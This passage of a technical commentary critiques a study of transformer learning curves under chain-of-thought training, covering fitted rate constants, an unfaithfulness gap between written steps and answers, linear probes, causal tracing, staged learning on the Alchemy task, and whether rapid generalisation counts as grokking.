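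| Ratio | Entities to sort | L | k | t₀ | Rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Rate without L (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3 | 0.887 | 5.67 | 86,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 3.6 | 4 | 0.842 | 7.45 | 148,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3.6 | 5 | 0.738 | 9.97 | 200,000 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 7.2 | 3 | 0.851 | 5.33 | 66,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 7.2 | 4 | 0.834 | 5.04 | 121,000 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 7.2 | 5 | 0.775 | 5.65 | 183,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
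| 12.6 | 3 | 0.906 | 6.45 | 55,000 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 12.6 | 4 | 0.862 | 6.36 | 85,000 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 12.6 | 5 | 0.795 | 7.02 | 118,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

At a ratio of 3.6, the rate rises from 2.6 to 2.9 between four and five entities, whereas the analogy predicts that it should fall whenever the model has more entities to sort. Much of the rise comes from dividing by L, which makes the rate higher when the ceiling is lower. Without this division, the rate stays level. The five-entity fit is also weak, because t₀ falls on the last training step and the data cover only the lower half of the curve.

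The rate should also rise with the ratio, but for four and five entities it falls as the ratio goes from 3.6 to 7.2, on either definition. Pengmei and colleagues attribute such exceptions to noise. The third prediction is that a higher temperature should make differences in difficulty matter less, so the gap between the three-entity and five-entity rates should narrow as the ratio rises. But the three-entity rate is 1.1, 2.4 and 1.8 times the five-entity rate at the three ratios.

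The values of t₀ are much more regular. In all nine fits, the rise comes later with more entities and sooner with a higher ratio. This result does not depend on the analogy.

For CoT, their formula adds two terms:

rate ∝ e^(−barrier for steps/temperature) + e^(−barrier for answer/temperature)

Rates add when either of two reactions can make the product alone. Here the answer comes after the steps and normally depends on them, so the times should add instead. If the steps alone had a rate of 10 and the answer alone a rate of 1, the formula would give 11, while two reactions in sequence would give 0.91. The problem is visible on Intersection, where the model learns the steps but never the answer. Training does teach both parts at once, because it supplies the correct steps, but the model still can't produce a correct output until it has learned the slower part.

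The researchers also liken learning to autocatalysis, in which a product speeds up its own formation. Autocatalysis gives a logistic curve in the number of steps, and they acknowledge that using the logarithm of the step count is an approximation that fits better. In this version, the growth constant halves each time the number of steps doubles. The curve is a useful summary of a run, but its good fit is not evidence that learning works through a mechanism like autocatalysis.

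### Right answers with wrong steps

For a period during training, the CoT models often gave the right answer after wrong steps. Pengmei and colleagues measure this with an *unfaithfulness gap*, the percentage of outputs with the right answer minus the percentage with both the right steps and the right answer. If 70% of outputs have the right answer but only 50% also have the right steps, the gap is 20 percentage points.

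On comparison and sorting, the gap starts near zero, widens as answers improve, and closes late in training. The gap is larger and lasts longer when there are more entities. The researchers conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow its written steps.

The gap can also appear without a shortcut. Suppose the model writes *12, 17, 8, Berlin*. Lima's size should be 9, so the steps are wrong, but Berlin still has the largest written size. If a model writes one random wrong size among three and then picks the city with the largest written size, it names the right city about two-thirds of the time. If each size is independently right 80% of the time, such a model would have a gap of at least 25 points while relying entirely on its steps. More entities also give it more chances to write a wrong size, which could explain why harder questions have larger gaps.

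The measure is even less suitable for sorting, because a partly correct answer gets partial credit. If the model writes every size correctly but then gives the order as *Lima, Berlin, Paris* instead of *Lima, Paris, Berlin*, it gets a third of the credit for its answer and none for the full output. This adds to the gap even though the steps are right and the answer is wrong.

Two more measurements would show whether the models ignore their steps: how often the answer contradicts the written sizes, and how often it changes when researchers edit a written size to make a different city the largest.

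Pengmei and colleagues caution against treating written steps as an explanation of how a model reached its answer, and recommend longer training to make the two match. Experiments on mazes give stronger support for the caution. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) questions the assumption that a correct answer requires correct intermediate steps. *Position* (2025) describes transformers that learned to solve mazes from the written traces of a search algorithm. Accuracy was high when the training traces were all correct or all irrelevant ones swapped in from elsewhere, and dipped only when the two kinds were mixed. Further training that rewarded correct solutions improved accuracy, but the traces stayed mostly invalid.

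The written steps are therefore more trustworthy when the model needs them to answer correctly. It doesn't need them for comparison, where answer-only training reached an accuracy of 0.91. For composition, accuracy on the same OOD questions was 0.00 without a written bridge entity and 1.00 with one, so the model very probably uses the bridge entity.

### Probes and causal tracing

Pengmei and colleagues also tested whether the answer could be read from the comparison models' hidden states, using a simple classifier called a *linear probe*. They probed every layer at points throughout training. In the answer-only model, the answer became readable gradually, from the middle layers towards the output. In the CoT model, it was readable at every layer, and they infer that the written steps had already simplified the problem.

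This inference depends on the probe's position. The appendix gives it as the last token of the question, where the model has not yet written anything and later tokens cannot affect the hidden state. If the CoT model was probed there, its written steps cannot explain the result.

The causal tracing measured how far each swapped hidden state lowered the log-probability of the right answer, instead of only whether the answer changed. In the answer-only models trained on the comparison and sorting tasks, the important states were in layers 1 to 7. In the CoT models trained on the same tasks, no state stood out.

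The question's lack of clear influence is understandable for sorting, because the written steps repeat each entity with its value and the model no longer needs the question. It is harder to explain for comparison, where the steps contain only values and the winner's name still has to come from the question. The altered run also barely tests how the written values affect the answer, since it changes only the question.

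On composition, by contrast, the CoT model showed a strong sequential pattern in the middle and upper layers, more like the answer-only models on the other tasks. The answer-only composition model failed on OOD questions, so the CoT model could not be compared with it. The sequential pattern conflicts with the researchers' general summary that CoT moves computation to earlier and more distributed states, and fits better with their narrower conclusion that CoT leads to different computation on different tasks. It is compatible with the two-stage circuit of Yao and colleagues but does not identify the circuit's parts.

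### Coarse answers before exact ones

A single accuracy curve can also hide several skills that develop at different times. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) separates such skills in a four-layer transformer with about two million parameters. The model answers without writing out steps. The paper's "stages" are phases of training, and it does not trace a circuit.

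The task comes from Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions change the properties of stones. Each puzzle has eight stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along an edge. The prompt gives examples of potions and their effects, and the model must predict the result of a new case. The model therefore gets the facts from the prompt rather than from its weights, and it is tested on new puzzles.

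In the composition version, the examples show single potions and the question applies two to five in a row. Saha and colleagues split accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = P(one of the eight stones) × P(reachable stone, given one of the eight) × P(right stone, given reachable)

With two potions, the model first learned to restrict its answers to the puzzle's eight stones, which gave an accuracy of 1/8. It then restricted them to the three reachable stones, which raised accuracy to 1/3, and finally learned to choose the correct one every time. In the decomposition version, the examples show sequences of potions, and the model has to work out the effect of a single potion. Accuracy again plateaued at 1/8, and the plateau lasted longer when the example sequences were longer. In composition, by contrast, questions with five potions took no longer to learn than questions with two.

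The experiment's design may partly explain this asymmetry. As the question gets longer, the input grows from 270 to 273 tokens in composition, but from 581 to 3,605 in decomposition. Moves on a cube also give the same result in any order, so the model can add up five potions without following them one by one, a shortcut that two-hop questions don't allow. The timings come from the earliest successful run for each random seed, and many other runs never learned the last skill. With five potions, that skill appeared in about 30% of composition runs and 13% of decomposition runs.

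The order of learning also depends on the cues in the prompt. When the researchers left out one potion pair's examples, the model learned to use the stones' reward values to pick out neighbouring stones before it learned which half of the cube contained the answer. Hiding the reward value of the stone in the question reversed that order. The researchers also froze one layer at a time after the model had learned to choose only from the eight stones. Freezing a layer delayed the later skills and sometimes prevented them, so the network was still making necessary changes while accuracy was flat.

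These plateaus alone do not show grokking. A model with an accuracy of 1/8 on new puzzles may have memorised its training puzzles, or it may not have learned those yet either.

### Does a fast rise count as grokking?

Pengmei and colleagues describe grokking as a sudden improvement in out-of-distribution accuracy long after in-distribution accuracy has become nearly perfect. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay as the number of passes through the data between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% validation accuracy, and counts a delay of zero as no grokking. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats grokking more as a matter of degree. A curve is more typical of grokking if the gap is longer, the fit to the training data is better and the jump is sharper.

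Under all of these accounts, a sharp rise is not enough to show grokking. Converting training steps into passes through the data roughly shows where a long delay is possible. The estimates below use training-set sizes calculated from the researchers' appendix.

| Task, 3 entities | Supervision | Passes to half the ceiling, ratio 3.6 | Passes to half the ceiling, ratio 12.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (largest) | CoT | 48 | 12 |
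| Comparison (largest) | Answer only | 362 | 67 |
| Sorting | CoT | 260 | 57 |

For composition with CoT, 3,000 steps are about three passes through the training data at a ratio of 12.6, or nine at 3.6. Wang and colleagues' answer-only model needed about 23 passes just to fit its training questions. The composition run is therefore too short to leave much room for a long plateau, and so is the similar run by Yao and colleagues. Neither should count as grokking without evidence that the models fitted their training data almost at once. Sorting with CoT is a better candidate, since hundreds of passes give the model plenty of time to memorise the training data before it generalises.

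The most useful missing measurement is training accuracy, plotted on the same axis as test accuracy and scored the same way. A CoT model that is given the correct steps may reach 99% on its training answers before it can write the whole output itself. Comparing that figure with accuracy on test outputs the model writes alone would show a delay between training and test accuracy caused only by the difference in scoring.

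The choice of threshold matters too. On the CoT comparison curve at a ratio of 3.6, accuracy reaches 90% of its ceiling at about 38,000 steps and 99% at about 99,000. The sorting models never reach a fixed threshold of 98% accuracy, because none of their ceilings is above 91%. Reporting several thresholds over several random seeds would show how much of a delay is due to the choice of threshold. Reporting test loss would also help, since it needs no threshold. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes grokking in loss as a period in which training loss falls but test loss does not, followed by a fall in test loss.

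Researchers would also need curves for unseen ID questions and for single facts about OOD entities. Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez (2025) argue in *Grokking Explained* that a shift between training and test data is a key factor in grokking. Splitting the data by entity creates such a shift. If ID test accuracy rises together with training accuracy and only OOD accuracy lags, the model learned a general procedure early, rather than first memorising whole questions, and took longer to apply it to entities that appeared less often in training.

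A run with no delay could still involve the same competition between memorising and general circuits that produces grokking elsewhere. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) cites work in which the delay grew exponentially with the size at which a network's weights were fixed. By that relationship, increasing the weights by a tenth of their critical size roughly doubles the time to generalise.

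Researchers could test this for CoT by training the same model with larger weights, weaker weight decay or fewer composed examples. If the test curve then stays flat for a while after the training curve rises, the original fast rise was grokking with a very short delay. If both curves slow down together, CoT has probably removed the memorising phase. Researchers could check this more directly by swapping hidden states in saved copies of the network to see whether it was already using the general circuit when it first fitted the training data.
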